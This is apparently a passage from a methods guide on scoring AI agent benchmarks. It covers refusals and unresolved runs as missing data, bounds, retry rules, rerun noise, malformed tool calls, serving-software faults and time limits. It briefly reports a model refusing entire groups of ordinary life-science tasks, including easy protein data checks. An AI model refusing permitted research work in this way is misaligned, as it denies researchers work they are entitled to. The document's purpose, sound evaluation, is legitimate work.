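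Researchers disagree about how to classify refusals. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) groups safety refusals with slow connections and rate limits as causes of answers missing completely at random. Refusals did not fit this description in *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on a benchmark of life-science research tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 108 of the 181 tasks in the benchmark's first two levels. These tasks fell into 32 groups, and the model refused every task in 12 groups and none in 16. It refused all ten data-checking tasks on proteins, which were easy for eight other models, and answered all four tasks in a genetics group that was hard for those models.

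Comparing the difficulty of refused and answered tasks is a common check, but it would have missed this pattern. Huang and colleagues made this comparison, using the other models' scores to measure difficulty, and found no significant difference (*p* = 0.47). They point out that this does not show that the refusals were random. Refusals can depend strongly on the subject and have almost no relation to average difficulty. A conditional score would then measure performance on a benchmark with much of its protein research removed.

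Unreadable answers can also follow a pattern. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages sway a model's yes-or-no judgements, 7% of 84,088 replies contained no readable verdict. The rate varied between experimental conditions by far more than chance would explain. It was 28% for Qwen3 30B and 22% for Claude Opus 4.6, but 0.05% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. By contrast, *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), which gave questionnaires to language models, found no link between Llama's missing answers and any item or topic. Evaluators should therefore check for patterns separately for each model and each cause.

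Missing-data theory developed around surveys, where someone who doesn't reply may never be reachable, but an evaluator can run an agent again. If an outage cut off the first run, a second is just as good. Rerunning helps less with other causes. A model that refused a task because of its content will probably refuse again. Repeating a timed-out task until a run finishes, as *EverydayBench* did, samples only runs that finish within the time limit, so it causes the same bias as leaving out the timeout.

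### Bounds and how to narrow them

Bounds avoid any assumption about why runs are unresolved. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, starts from an identity, which for agent runs reads:

success rate = (rate in resolved runs × share resolved) + (rate in unresolved runs × share unresolved)

The evaluator knows everything on the right except the success rate in unresolved runs, which must lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives S/(S+F+U), and setting it to 1 gives (S+U)/(S+F+U). Any narrower range needs an assumption about the unresolved runs that the results can't confirm. Stronger assumptions can narrow the range further but make the conclusion less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

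The drawback is that the gap between the bounds equals the share of runs left unresolved. At Terminal-Bench's rate of infrastructure errors, the gap would be about 27 points. Adding runs doesn't narrow it unless a larger share is resolved.

Coppock and colleagues narrow the bounds by choosing a random subsample of the people whose outcomes are missing, trying intensively to reach them, and applying the bounds only to those who still don't respond. An evaluator could do the same with model B by drawing 10 of its 30 unresolved runs at random, fixing whatever stopped them and running those tasks again. Suppose 5 succeed, 3 fail and 2 are still unresolved. The success rate for this group is then between 50% and 70%. Applying that range to all 30 unresolved runs adds 15 to 21 points to B's 55%, which puts its overall score between 70% and 76%. The ten reruns narrow the bounds from 30 points wide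 to 6, but with so few reruns, chance adds several points of uncertainty at each end.

The draw has to be random. If the evaluator reruns the ten that look easiest to fix, the success rate of those ten may not apply to the other twenty. The method also needs what Coppock and colleagues call outcome stability, meaning that the second attempt to collect an outcome gives the same answer as the first would have. In surveys, this fails if people answer differently face to face than by post, or if payment for replying changes their answers. For agents, it can fail if the provider has updated the model, or if the prompt that stops refusals also changes how the model works. A rerun with a new prompt may show what the agent can do without showing what users get with the old prompt.

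Bounds cover only the uncertainty from unresolved runs, so an evaluator must also account for chance. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) accounted for both when it tested how well models predict individual people's answers under different conditions. When every missing answer was allowed to be anything from perfect to completely wrong, 256 of 270 comparisons still showed which condition had the larger prediction error. Only 102 did after the analysis also allowed for chance in which people took part.

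### Everyone assigned, or only those who complied

Clinical researchers have long faced a version of the choice between counting all runs and counting only resolved ones. An intention-to-treat analysis counts every patient in their assigned group, including those who stopped taking the drug. A per-protocol analysis counts only patients who followed the plan. Patients who keep taking a drug may be healthier or have fewer side effects than those who stop, so excluding those who stop can undo the balance created by random assignment. Ding and Li explain that the intention-to-treat result shows the effect of assigning a treatment. To measure the effect of receiving it, researchers estimate the result among people who would comply with either assignment.

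S/(S+F+U) resembles an intention-to-treat result in a clinical trial, and S/(S+F) a per-protocol one. But trials depend on random assignment because a patient usually can't be in both groups, whereas two models' scores are comparable because both can attempt the same tasks. Dropping unresolved runs spoils that comparison by leaving each model with a different set of tasks. There is also more reason to count a refusal against a model than a missed dose against a drug, because the refusal is the model's own behaviour.

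Some outcomes exist only for subjects who reach a certain point. Ding and Li give the example of a job-training programme's effect on hourly wages, which unemployed people don't have. If the programme brings less skilled people into work, the average wage of those employed could fall even if the programme raised the wages of everyone who would have had a job anyway. As *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) explains for medical trials, comparing only the survivors of two treatments compares two different populations. Counting death as a bad outcome solves this, but *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) notes that the result then mixes the treatment's effect on survival with its effect on the survivors. Counting unresolved runs as failures likewise mixes how often an agent gets stuck with how well it performs on the runs it completes.

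Principal stratification deals with the problem by comparing only people who would reach the outcome under either treatment, such as those who would have a job with or without the training. But researchers can't identify these people, because they see each person's result only with the training or only without it.

For agents, the evaluator can often see which tasks belong in the comparison. Suppose agents C and D each attempt 100 shopping tasks in which they should ask before paying. C reaches the payment page in 90 tasks and pays without asking in 19 of them (21%). D reaches it in 40 and pays without asking in 6 (15%). D's rate is lower because it reaches the page only in simple tasks. In the 40 tasks where both reach it, C pays without asking in 4 (10%) and D in 6 (15%). C's other 15 violations are in tasks where D doesn't reach the payment page.

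*Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) uses such a rule in an experiment on security agents that compares a real intervention with a placebo. In its study of Gemini 3.7 Flash, a pair of runs counts only if both reach the point of intervention and neither has an infrastructure failure. The paper also reports bounds where exclusions affect the set of pairs.

This remedy is incomplete with one run per task, because an agent may reach the payment page on one attempt and not the next, and the attempts that reach it may be unusual. Running each task several times shows how often each agent gets there. An evaluator can also save the shopping site at the payment page and start both agents from that point, which researchers can't do for patients who have died. Starting there measures what an agent does on a page it may rarely reach by itself, so this method suits a developer who expects the next version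 to reach it more often. Limiting the comparison to tasks where both agents can reach the page may also leave out the tasks that matter most.

### Retries change the question

A retry rule can move a score from one row of the first table to another. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, fails with probability *f* and is unresolved with probability *u*. If the evaluator repeats unresolved runs, up to *r* attempts in total, the chance of a success is:

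s(1 + u + u² + … + u^(r−1)) = s(1 − u^r)/(1 − u)

With one attempt, this is simply *s*, the score with unresolved runs counted as failures. As *r* grows, it approaches s/(s+f), the score with those runs left out. For models A and B, the results are:

| Attempts allowed per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% |
| 2 | 66% | 72% |
| 3 | 67% | 76% |
| No limit | 67% | 79% |

A single retry puts B ahead. This calculation assumes that all tasks are alike and that a second attempt has the same chances as the first. If B refuses the same 30 tasks every time, it stays at 55% however many retries it gets. The retry limit should therefore match the limit in the product if the score is meant to show what users get.

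Retrying runs until they are resolved can give a different score from leaving out unresolved runs when some tasks are finished less often than others. Suppose an agent always finishes one task and succeeds 90% of the time, but finishes a harder task only half the time and succeeds in 20% of the runs it finishes. If it attempts each task equally often, leaving out unresolved runs gives a score of 67%, because the harder task contributes half as many results. Retrying until both tasks have a result gives 55%, the plain average of 90% and 20%. Retries restore each task's weight, but they can't remove bias within a task if the runs that finish are the ones that were going well.

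The decision to retry a run has to depend on why it failed, not on the score. If a model succeeds half the time, and the evaluator reruns half of its failures because they look suspicious, the reported success rate will be 62.5% (50% plus half of 25%). A fixed rule limits the evaluator's freedom to choose which runs to repeat. For example, the evaluator could rerun every infrastructure failure once and report bounds for any that are still unresolved. Such a rule requires knowing why each run ended. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records this so that score changes caused by failed requests aren't attributed to an agent's reasoning.

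*Beyond End-to-End Success* reports infrastructure failures separately and does not replace them with reruns. The original plan for its Gemini 2.5 study didn't cover runs cut short by such failures, so the researchers wrote a rule for them before looking at the outcomes. The plan for the later Gemini 3.7 study included the rule from the start. Replacing failed runs and leaving them unreplaced are both defensible if the evaluator sets the policy in advance and applies it to every model.

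Retrying real failures as well as unresolved runs changes what the score measures. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, while pass^*k*, the measure used in τ-Bench, is the chance that all of them do. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) calculated both from ten attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software bugs. With one scaffold, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times. Pass@*k* is relevant to a user who can tell which attempt worked, perhaps by running tests, and pass^*k* to one who leaves the agent unattended and needs it to succeed every time.

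### Telling rerun noise from the scoring rule

Scores also vary when the rules stay the same. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two scaffolds, each at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. They put each of the twelve combinations through the whole benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, had a median of 1.5 points across the combinations.

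Runs still varied at temperature zero, which in theory removes the randomness. Small differences in how the hardware rounds and groups calculations can change a word, which then affects everything that follows. In one pair of these runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

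A stable average can hide large changes on individual tasks. In six passes through a smaller version of the benchmark, *SWE-agent* (2024) scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, which its developers considered relatively low variance. Yet it solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once, so different passes must have solved different tasks. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that use business software, the same model scored 0 in one run and 0.679 in another, although the software started in an identical state.

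Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many passes through the benchmark each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the 5% significance level. If the standard deviation between passes is 1.5 percentage points, it takes 2 passes to detect an improvement of 5 points, 9 for 2 points and 36 for 1 point. These numbers fit the standard formula *n* ≈ 16σ²/δ², where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the improvement.

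Models A and B attempted only 100 tasks, a fifth as many as SWE-Bench-Verified contains, so their scores should vary about √5 times as much between runs if the tasks are otherwise similar. That gives a standard deviation of about 3.4 points for each model and 4.7 for the difference between them, so A's lead of 5 points could easily be noise. B's rise from 55% to 79% under a different scoring rule can't be, because both figures come from the same 100 transcripts. More passes would make each figure more precise but would not narrow the gap between them. An evaluator can measure the effect of a scoring rule by applying each rule to the same transcripts, and measure rerun noise by repeating the evaluation under one rule.

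Changing the retry limit, prompt or parser may require new runs, which brings noise back into the comparison. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) faced a similar problem in *JudgeSense*, which tested whether rewording a question changes the verdicts of language models acting as judges. They also repeated each wording unchanged, and compared how often a judge's verdicts agreed across wordings with how often they agreed when the wording stayed the same.

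Simple subtraction can mislead when a judge often contradicts itself, because its agreement is already low and a change in wording can't lower it much further. One judge seemed less sensitive to wording inside an agent harness than when the researchers called it directly, but only because its agreement with itself had fallen sharply. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about sensitivity where a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. Agents may well be less consistent than that on individual tasks, so an evaluator who changes the setup should run both the old and new versions several times and compare their averages.

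## Handling malformed answers and tool calls

A tool call passes through several pieces of software between the model and the tool. If the call gets lost, the transcript may show only that the agent did nothing. The cause could be the model, the prompt, the parser or the company that runs the model, and an evaluator needs to know which before deciding how to score the run.

### One tool call, broken four ways

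Suppose an agent books appointments for a clinic, and a patient asks whether a consultation is free on Friday morning. The agent has a tool called `check_availability`. Its schema, a formal description of valid input, requires an appointment type, a start time and an end time. The model should write something like this:

```
{"name": "check_availability",
 "arguments": {"appointment_type": "consultation",
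               "start_time": "2026-12-11T08:00",
               "end_time": "2026-12-11T12:00"}}
```

The model receives the schema only as text in its prompt, as Tang and Zheng explain in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (2026). Serving software, which runs the model and handles requests to it, writes this text using the model's chat template, a pattern for laying out messages and tools as continuous text. Once the model has replied, a parser looks for a tool call in the reply and turns the call into a structured message. The harness checks this message against the schema, runs the tool and gives the model the list of free slots.

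| Fault | What the model writes | What happens | Who may be at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid syntax | The same call without its last brace | The parser cannot read it | The model, or the harness if a token limit cut the reply short |
| Wrong tool name | `check_calendar` | The harness finds no such tool | The model, or the serving software if the tool list never reached the prompt |
| Missing argument | A call with no end time | The schema check fails | The model, or the prompt if nothing in it indicated an end time |
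| Wrong wrapper | The correct call, but inside a code block | The parser finds no call | The prompt if it didn't specify the wrapper, the parser or provider if they handle the model's usual format badly, otherwise the model |

Real failures can combine several of these problems. In the support thread *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, a customer of the provider Groq posted a call in which the model had repeated the opening marker, inserted the Spanish word for "function" and named the tool `check_check_availability`.

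Formatting errors can make a model seem unable to do a task that it does correctly. In *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026), models predict what a simulated tool will return and how the stored data will change. In the 20 cases where the tool should return an error, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the expected reply only 15% of the time but always predicted the stored data correctly. It had written the error message without the status field and outer structure that should have enclosed it. Liu and colleagues regard this as a formatting artefact and compare models mainly on their predictions of the stored data.

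To diagnose a malformed answer or tool call, an evaluator needs the exact prompt the model received and the raw reply before any parsing, because the broken text alone may not be enough to identify the cause.

### When the serving software is at fault

Some tool-call failures happen before the model runs. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, rejects requests that include tools if the model's template doesn't support them. Tang and Zheng found that it rejected every such request for Phi-3 and Gemma-3. After retrying, their harness saved a generic error message as the model's reply. Anyone counting tool calls in the transcripts would have given both models 0%, although neither had run. Another program, llama.cpp, accepted the same request for the same model files. When Tang and Zheng put the tool list in the prompt as ordinary text, every reply they got from the 4-billion-parameter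 Gemma-3 was a valid call, although the model often stopped responding after the first one.

Faults can be harder to spot when the model does run. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 model on the vLLM serving program. On a test of about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls, while vLLM produced 218. Most of the failures disappeared when an engineer built the prompt by hand and sent it directly to the model, which showed that the model was not the main problem.

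There were three faults. vLLM dropped a setting that tells the template to mark the start of the model's turn, so the model continued the conversation as plain text. It also converted empty messages into a list, which the template printed into the prompt. Finally, the parser expected call identifiers in the form `functions.search:2` and crashed when the model wrote `search:2`, discarding the whole call even if the rest was valid.

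Repairs raised the number of valid calls from 218 to 1,007, but the share of attempted calls that were valid fell from 88% of 248 to 76% of 1,325, because the model attempted many more. An evaluator who tracked only that share would have concluded that the repairs made things worse. Some of the remaining errors came from the model itself, such as calls to a tool that appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available. Moonshot's service blocks such calls while the model is writing, so its customers don't see them.

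Several companies may serve the same open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests whether they produce equally valid tool calls. These are some of its results for Kimi K2 Thinking on 15 November 2025:

| Provider or serving program | Calls attempted | Valid calls | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,958 | 1,958 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,703 | 1,703 | 100% |
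| SiliconFlow | 2,119 | 2,097 | 99.0% |
| GMICloud | 1,850 | 1,775 | 95.9% |
| SGLang | 1,874 | 1,790 | 95.5% |
| vLLM | 2,128 | 1,856 | 87.2% |
| Parasail | 2,108 | 1,837 | 87.1% |

With some providers, about one call in eight was invalid, compared with none on the official service. Counting only invalid calls would miss that Fireworks, which made none, attempted 255 fewer calls than Moonshot. The test therefore also measures whether a provider's version calls tools on the same requests as the official one. EvalScope's *k2 verifier*, another implementation of the test, gives a similarity of 0.73 as the rough pass mark. Moonshot competes with these companies to sell access to the model, and its own service is the standard of comparison, so the results show departures from the official version more reliably than they show which version is best.

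In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot says it built a broader set of tests after users reported strange benchmark scores. Wrong settings for parameters such as temperature caused many of these scores, but Moonshot also found widespread differences between its own service and others. Such differences also occur with models other than Kimi and outside tool calls. *DiFR* (2025) sent 2,000 prompts to five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B and found that some departed much further than others from a reference copy of the model.

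Changing the interface can reverse the order of two models. With Ollama's default method, 60% of Llama-3.2-3B's turns contained a valid call, averaged over runs, compared with 23% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. When Tang and Zheng described the tools in the prompt instead, Llama fell to 44% and Qwen rose to 84%. Llama has built-in support for structured calls, which the prompt method doesn't use. As Tang and Zheng point out, eight runs per model are too few to rank the models under either method, but the results are still a reason to distrust a ranking based on a single interface. The vLLM repairs involved only one model, so they show how far a fix can move a score but not whether it can change a ranking.

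An evaluator who can't fix such a fault can leave the model out instead of scoring it zero for a failure it didn't cause. *ToolFailBench* (2026) did this with one model whose raw output was invalid because of a fault in the template or in the software that turns tokens back into text.

### How common malformed output is

Malformed output is much more common in small models than in large ones. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 150 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of whether models produce the right tool call. Each model did every task ten times at temperature zero.

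| Model | Malformed outputs in 1,500 runs | Share of all runs | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 130 | 8.7% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 | 1.3% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2 | 0.1% | under 1% |

The two larger models failed mostly by making well-formed calls with wrong arguments. Even for the 8B model, repairing malformed calls could add at most 8.7 percentage points to its score of about 71%, leaving it just short of the 70B model.

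These tasks need only one reply. *WorldBench* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,600 office tasks of up to 30 steps, such as updating a spreadsheet and emailing a colleague. The agent had to write each action as JSON, a common text format for structured data. Average malformed actions per task ranged from 0.40 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 5.10 for EuroLLM-9B. Gemini 3.5 Flash had almost no malformed output on BFCL but averaged 1.70 malformed actions per task in *WorldBench*, which is more than 5% of its steps even if it used all 30 every time. The two benchmarks differ in many ways, including the interface. The model used its provider's built-in tool calling on BFCL but had to write the JSON itself in *WorldBench*.

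Agents failed mostly for reasons other than malformed actions. Ranaldi and colleagues read 400 failed transcripts and attributed 9.6% of the failures to schema violations (prose instead of an action, an action wrapped in a code block, or a missing argument) and 24.6% to editing a file whose name was similar to the right one. Across all failed runs, the most common outcome was wrong output for the stronger models and reaching the step limit for the smallest ones. Malformed actions may use up steps, but this explains little of the difference between models, because raising the limit from 30 to 50 improved EuroLLM-9B's score only from 10.8% to 11.9%.

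A model can make many format errors and still come first. *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models, now old, on household tasks in a simulated home. On one set of tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 1.54 format errors per run and had the highest success rate, at 64.0%. GPT-4o made fewer than one error in 100 runs and succeeded in 56.3%. InternVL2.5-8B made 8.04 errors per run and succeeded in 2.0%. On a second set of household tasks, Claude made no format errors, so a model's error rate on one benchmark may not apply to another.

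Some format errors come from a resource limit rather than a model's formatting habits. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested how long models can carry out a simple procedure without a mistake. They gave each model a list of words, each with a number, then named words one at a time. The model had to keep a running total of the numbers and write it between answer tags. To check whether bad formatting explained the results, they counted replies without the tags or without a whole number between them. The share was generally around 10%, too low to explain most of the errors. But the smallest Gemma model began to fail the check late in its runs because its context window was full.

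Definitions affect these rates too. Ranaldi and colleagues treat a missing argument as a schema violation, while Chen and colleagues count it as a wrong argument. The method of averaging can matter even more. Tang and Zheng found that when the tools were described in the prompt, 85% of the smallest Qwen model's turns, pooled across runs, contained a valid call, but the average of the rates for each run was only 34%. Seven of the eight runs broke down within two turns, and the eighth repeated valid calls for 41 turns. The average over runs is the better measure of how often an agent gets stuck.

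Even when few outputs are malformed, many tool calls can be invalid. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026), the parser could read 11,978 of 12,000 replies by a small Qwen model to one set of prompts. Between 10% and 50% of the calls kept for analysis were still invalid, depending on the source of the prompts.

### Parsing, retrying, repairing and forcing

A strict parser, which accepts only the specified format, is easy to reproduce but can greatly understate a model's ability. In *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026), only 5.53% of watt-tool-8B's answers matched the required format, but it was the best open-weight model at choosing the right tool, with an F1 of 0.883. A grader that rejected every badly formatted answer would have ranked it near the bottom.

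A lenient parser accepts variations and may credit a model with calls it never made. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that a 200-token limit cut off 352 of 500 replies from a Qwen model while it was still reasoning. The parser searched the unfinished reasoning and returned the first tool on its list that the model had mentioned. The researchers later changed the rule so that unfinished reasoning counts as no call. In a finished reply, the parser looks for a tool name in the proper JSON field, then at the start of the answer, and finally anywhere in the text. With a live agent, the same mistake could be dangerous because the harness might carry out an action that the model had considered and rejected.

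The harness can instead return an error and let the model try again. *WorldBench* allows one retry with a reminder to use JSON, and counts an action as malformed only if the retry also fails. This is closer to the way many products work. For example, Groq's staff told customers in the same support thread that failed calls now return an error so their software can repeat the request. But retries use extra time and tokens, and they hide first-attempt errors unless the harness logs those separately.

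Repeating an identical request at temperature zero may not help. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, only one of the 150 tasks changed between right and wrong over ten runs of Llama 3.1 8B, so the model's 130 malformed outputs probably came from about 13 tasks that produced malformed output in all ten runs. Adding an error message gives the model new information. But it may be better to remove the failed call from the conversation, because models can copy bad examples. Moonshot's engineers told vLLM's developers that Kimi K2 may write faulty identifiers after seeing faulty ones, and Moonshot's own service corrects old identifiers before passing them to the model.

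Repairing the output means changing the text without asking the model again. A script can safely remove the code block markers around a complete call or add a missing final brace. It should not supply the clinic agent's missing end time, even if noon is an obvious guess, because choosing the arguments is part of the task. Changing `check_calendar` to `check_availability` is also risky, since it credits the model with a choice it didn't make. It is sensible to repair only output that can be read in one way, and to apply the same rules to every model.

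Constrained decoding prevents malformed output altogether by stopping the model from choosing any token that would break the required format. Tang and Zheng tried it on nine small models, and each produced a valid call in all eight trials. But a model that has to call a tool on every turn has no way to end the run. In full runs, the weaker models went on for hundreds of turns, and one had reached 869 when the researchers cut it off. The schema therefore needs an option to finish or reply in words.

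### Do required formats make models reason worse?

Constrained decoding may also make a model's answers worse by forcing them into a format. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues gave models reasoning problems, including school mathematics, and asked for answers either in free text or in formats such as JSON. Stricter formats generally lowered scores on reasoning, though they helped on some classification tasks. On one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning could not contribute to the answer.

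The company .txt, which makes constrained-decoding software, replied in *Say What You Mean* (2024) that the comparison was unfair because the prompts differed as well as the formats. It repeated three of the reasoning tasks on a small Llama model with better-matched prompts, and constrained output scored slightly higher on all three. The company had a commercial interest in this result, but its objection is sound, because changing the prompt and the format together makes it impossible to tell which one lowered the score.

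The running-total experiment suggests that a format can hurt performance when it leaves no room for working. Sinha and colleagues told the models to give only the total. Qwen3-8B often broke the format by doing the sum inside the answer tags, writing "39 + 51 = 90" where only "90" was allowed. When the researchers turned on the model's thinking mode, which let it work out the answer first, format errors became negligible. This result supports letting models reason before they fill in the format, rather than abandoning formats.

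The evidence so far shows that constrained decoding does little harm to the accuracy of tool calls. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested it on BFCL. For Llama and Mistral models that already wrote valid calls every time, constrained decoding changed the share of correct calls by 0.0 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 points and the share of correct calls by 5.5 points.

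Constrained decoding may have a more serious effect on whether a model calls a tool at all. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) studies models that stop calling tools when they have to produce structured output. In more than 200 queries, it found no calls in either the structured field of the reply or the raw text, which rules out a parser error. One possible explanation is that a format designed for the final answer leaves no valid way to write a tool call first. Evaluators who use constrained decoding should check that the number of tool calls hasn't fallen sharply, and that the model can still decline to call a tool when none is suitable. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, accuracy at declining to call a tool ranged from 46% to 91.5% across models, a wider spread than for the calls themselves.

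### Is a format error a real failure?

Researchers disagree on how to treat format errors. Sinha and colleagues tried to prevent them with clear instructions and worked examples, but counted any that remained as a limitation of the model. There is a good case for this, since the clinic's patients gain nothing from an agent that knows which slot to look up but can't send the request, and a competent agent should be able to follow a clearly stated format. A generous repair rule would also hide the difference between a model that needs the repair and one that doesn't.

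The opposing argument is that an hour's work may fix the error. If a few lines of code remove it on almost any task, it is a spurious failure in METR's scheme, and evaluators should not count it as inability.

Both arguments assume something about the malformed calls that an evaluator can check. The evaluator can repair the format, grade the repaired calls and report the agent's scores before and after the repair. The Qwen3-8B result shows why the repaired calls need grading, although it came from forcing valid output during generation rather than repairing it afterwards. Valid calls rose by 15.5 points, but correct calls rose by only 5.5. Counting all the malformed calls as failures would have hidden that 5.5-point gain, and counting them all as successes would have overstated the score by 10 points.

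If a task takes only one call, the evaluator can repair the saved text and grade it. In a longer run, the agent's later steps depended on the call having failed, so the evaluator has to either execute the repaired call and let the agent continue from there, or rerun the evaluation twice, once with the repair built into the parser and once with the original setup for comparison. Running the repair code on calls that were already valid also helps, because if any of their scores change, the code is altering more than the format.

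## Timeouts, resource limits and runs that were never graded

An agent can make only valid tool calls and still score zero because it hit a limit or the grader never ran. Evaluators set the limits and decide what starts the grader, so such a zero may reflect their choices more than the agent's ability.

### What each limit counts

Harnesses commonly limit five things, and each limit can stop a run for reasons unrelated to how well the agent works.

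| Limit | What uses it up | What can change it without changing the agent's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Model replies, tool calls and waiting | A slow or busy server |
| Tokens | The text the model reads and writes | A scaffold that resends a long history at every step |
| Steps | Tool calls or messages | A scaffold that packs several commands into one call |
| Memory | Programs the agent runs | The container software and the number of processor cores |
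| Cost | Tokens multiplied by their price | A price change or an accounting error |

The time an agent needs depends most on the server's speed. Suppose an agent has 15 minutes for a task and needs to write 60,000 tokens to solve it. At 100 tokens a second, the writing takes 10 minutes and the agent passes, but at 30 tokens a second it would take 33 minutes, so the agent would time out and score zero.

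A token limit doesn't depend on server speed, but evaluators have to say which tokens count. According to Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a public implementation of a customer-service benchmark, one airline evaluation with GPT-5 nano might use about 60.5 million tokens. The model writes only 2.7 million of them and reads the rest, which is mostly the same conversation repeated. Many providers also cap the length of a single reply, so a reply can be cut off before it is finished even when most of the total token budget is left.

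Token and step limits also favour different working styles. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each solved about 34% of tasks. According to Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol used about half as many tokens but took more steps. Fable 5 would therefore lose more from a tight token limit, and GPT-5.6 Sol from a tight step limit. Token use varies even more between scaffolds. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three scaffolds and found up to a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task, although changing the scaffold shifted a model's pass rate by no more than 8 percentage points. A token limit that is ample for one scaffold could cut off most runs in another.

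Too little memory can make a correct solution fail. The Terminal-Bench (2026) notes on version 2.1 identify eight tasks in version 2.0 whose resource budgets were too small for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. Z.ai had already repaired the environments of all 89 tasks, for example by hiding some processor cores from a task whose parallel builds ran out of memory. According to *Benchmarks as Software*, Z.ai reported that these repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

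Whether an agent reaches a cost limit depends on prices, which have little to do with skill. In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each solved 58.2% of tasks with 1.5 billion tokens, but the full evaluation cost about $3,300 for Astra and $600 for Sol. A $1,000 budget would have covered all of Sol's evaluation but less than a third of Astra's.

### When a limit is part of the task

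A limit is part of the task if exceeding it would also be a failure outside the test. An agent that has to restore a website within an hour has failed if it takes three. The agent should know about such a deadline, because part of the skill is choosing an approach that can be completed in time. Terminal-Bench began telling agents their time limit in version 3.0.

A time limit can also be a rule of the competition, even if no user has that deadline. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes an entry by OpenBlock Labs that seemed to have taken first place. The company had given its agent 30 minutes for every task, when most tasks allowed 5. This lengthened the limit on 75 tasks, shortened it on 3 and left 2 unchanged. Terminal-Bench withdrew the score because the agent had not taken the same test as its competitors. The company resubmitted with the correct limits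 and still came first.

Giving every agent the same limits is fair in one sense, but it doesn't ensure that an evaluation measures ability. Task contributors set the budgets for Terminal-Bench 2.0 based on their own resource use. On version 2.1, more than half of all failed runs still ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI scaffold to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code.

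*Benchmarks as Software* tested the effect of the time limit by raising it to as much as 32 times the original. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own scaffold. The longer limit closed most of that gap. For GPT-5.4 mini, it cut a 30-point gap to 5 points. An earlier abstract of the study calls the effect "wall-clock-bound rather than capability-bound", meaning that Codex's advantage at the standard limit came mainly from speed rather than from making the models more capable.

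The experiment doesn't show why Terminus-2 was slower. The agent could have used a slower connection to the model, needed more steps or prompted the model to write more. An evaluator can separate these causes by logging how long the agent waits for replies, how long its tools run and how many tokens each reply contains.

A timeout also doesn't imply that the agent was about to succeed. Small models such as Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B solved many more tasks as the time limit rose, but their gains levelled off well before they had solved every task. With the extra time, some runs that would have timed out ended in real failures instead.

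### Calibrating a limit

If a time limit is not part of the task, the evaluator should set it high enough not to affect the score. To find such a limit, the evaluator can run the agents with far more time than they should need, record when each successful run finished, and calculate what the score would have been under shorter limits.

| Time limit | Successes by agent E | Successes by agent F |
|---|---|---|
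| 30 minutes | 41 | 22 |
| 1 hour | 48 | 37 |
| 2 hours | 50 | 49 |
| 4 hours | 50 | 53 |
| 8 hours | 50 | 53 |

Four hours is the shortest limit in the table that leaves both scores unchanged. Two hours would be enough for E, but F would lose four successes. At 30 minutes, E would appear almost twice as good as F.

The results for shorter limits in such a table are only estimates. An agent told it has 30 minutes may choose a quicker method than one told it has eight hours. An agent may also finish the work and then keep checking it, so the files it had at the 30-minute mark might already have passed. Both effects make short limits look more harmful than they would be, so the evaluator should confirm the chosen limit with fresh runs. That limit is safe only for agents like those in the calibration, and a slower model may need a different limit.

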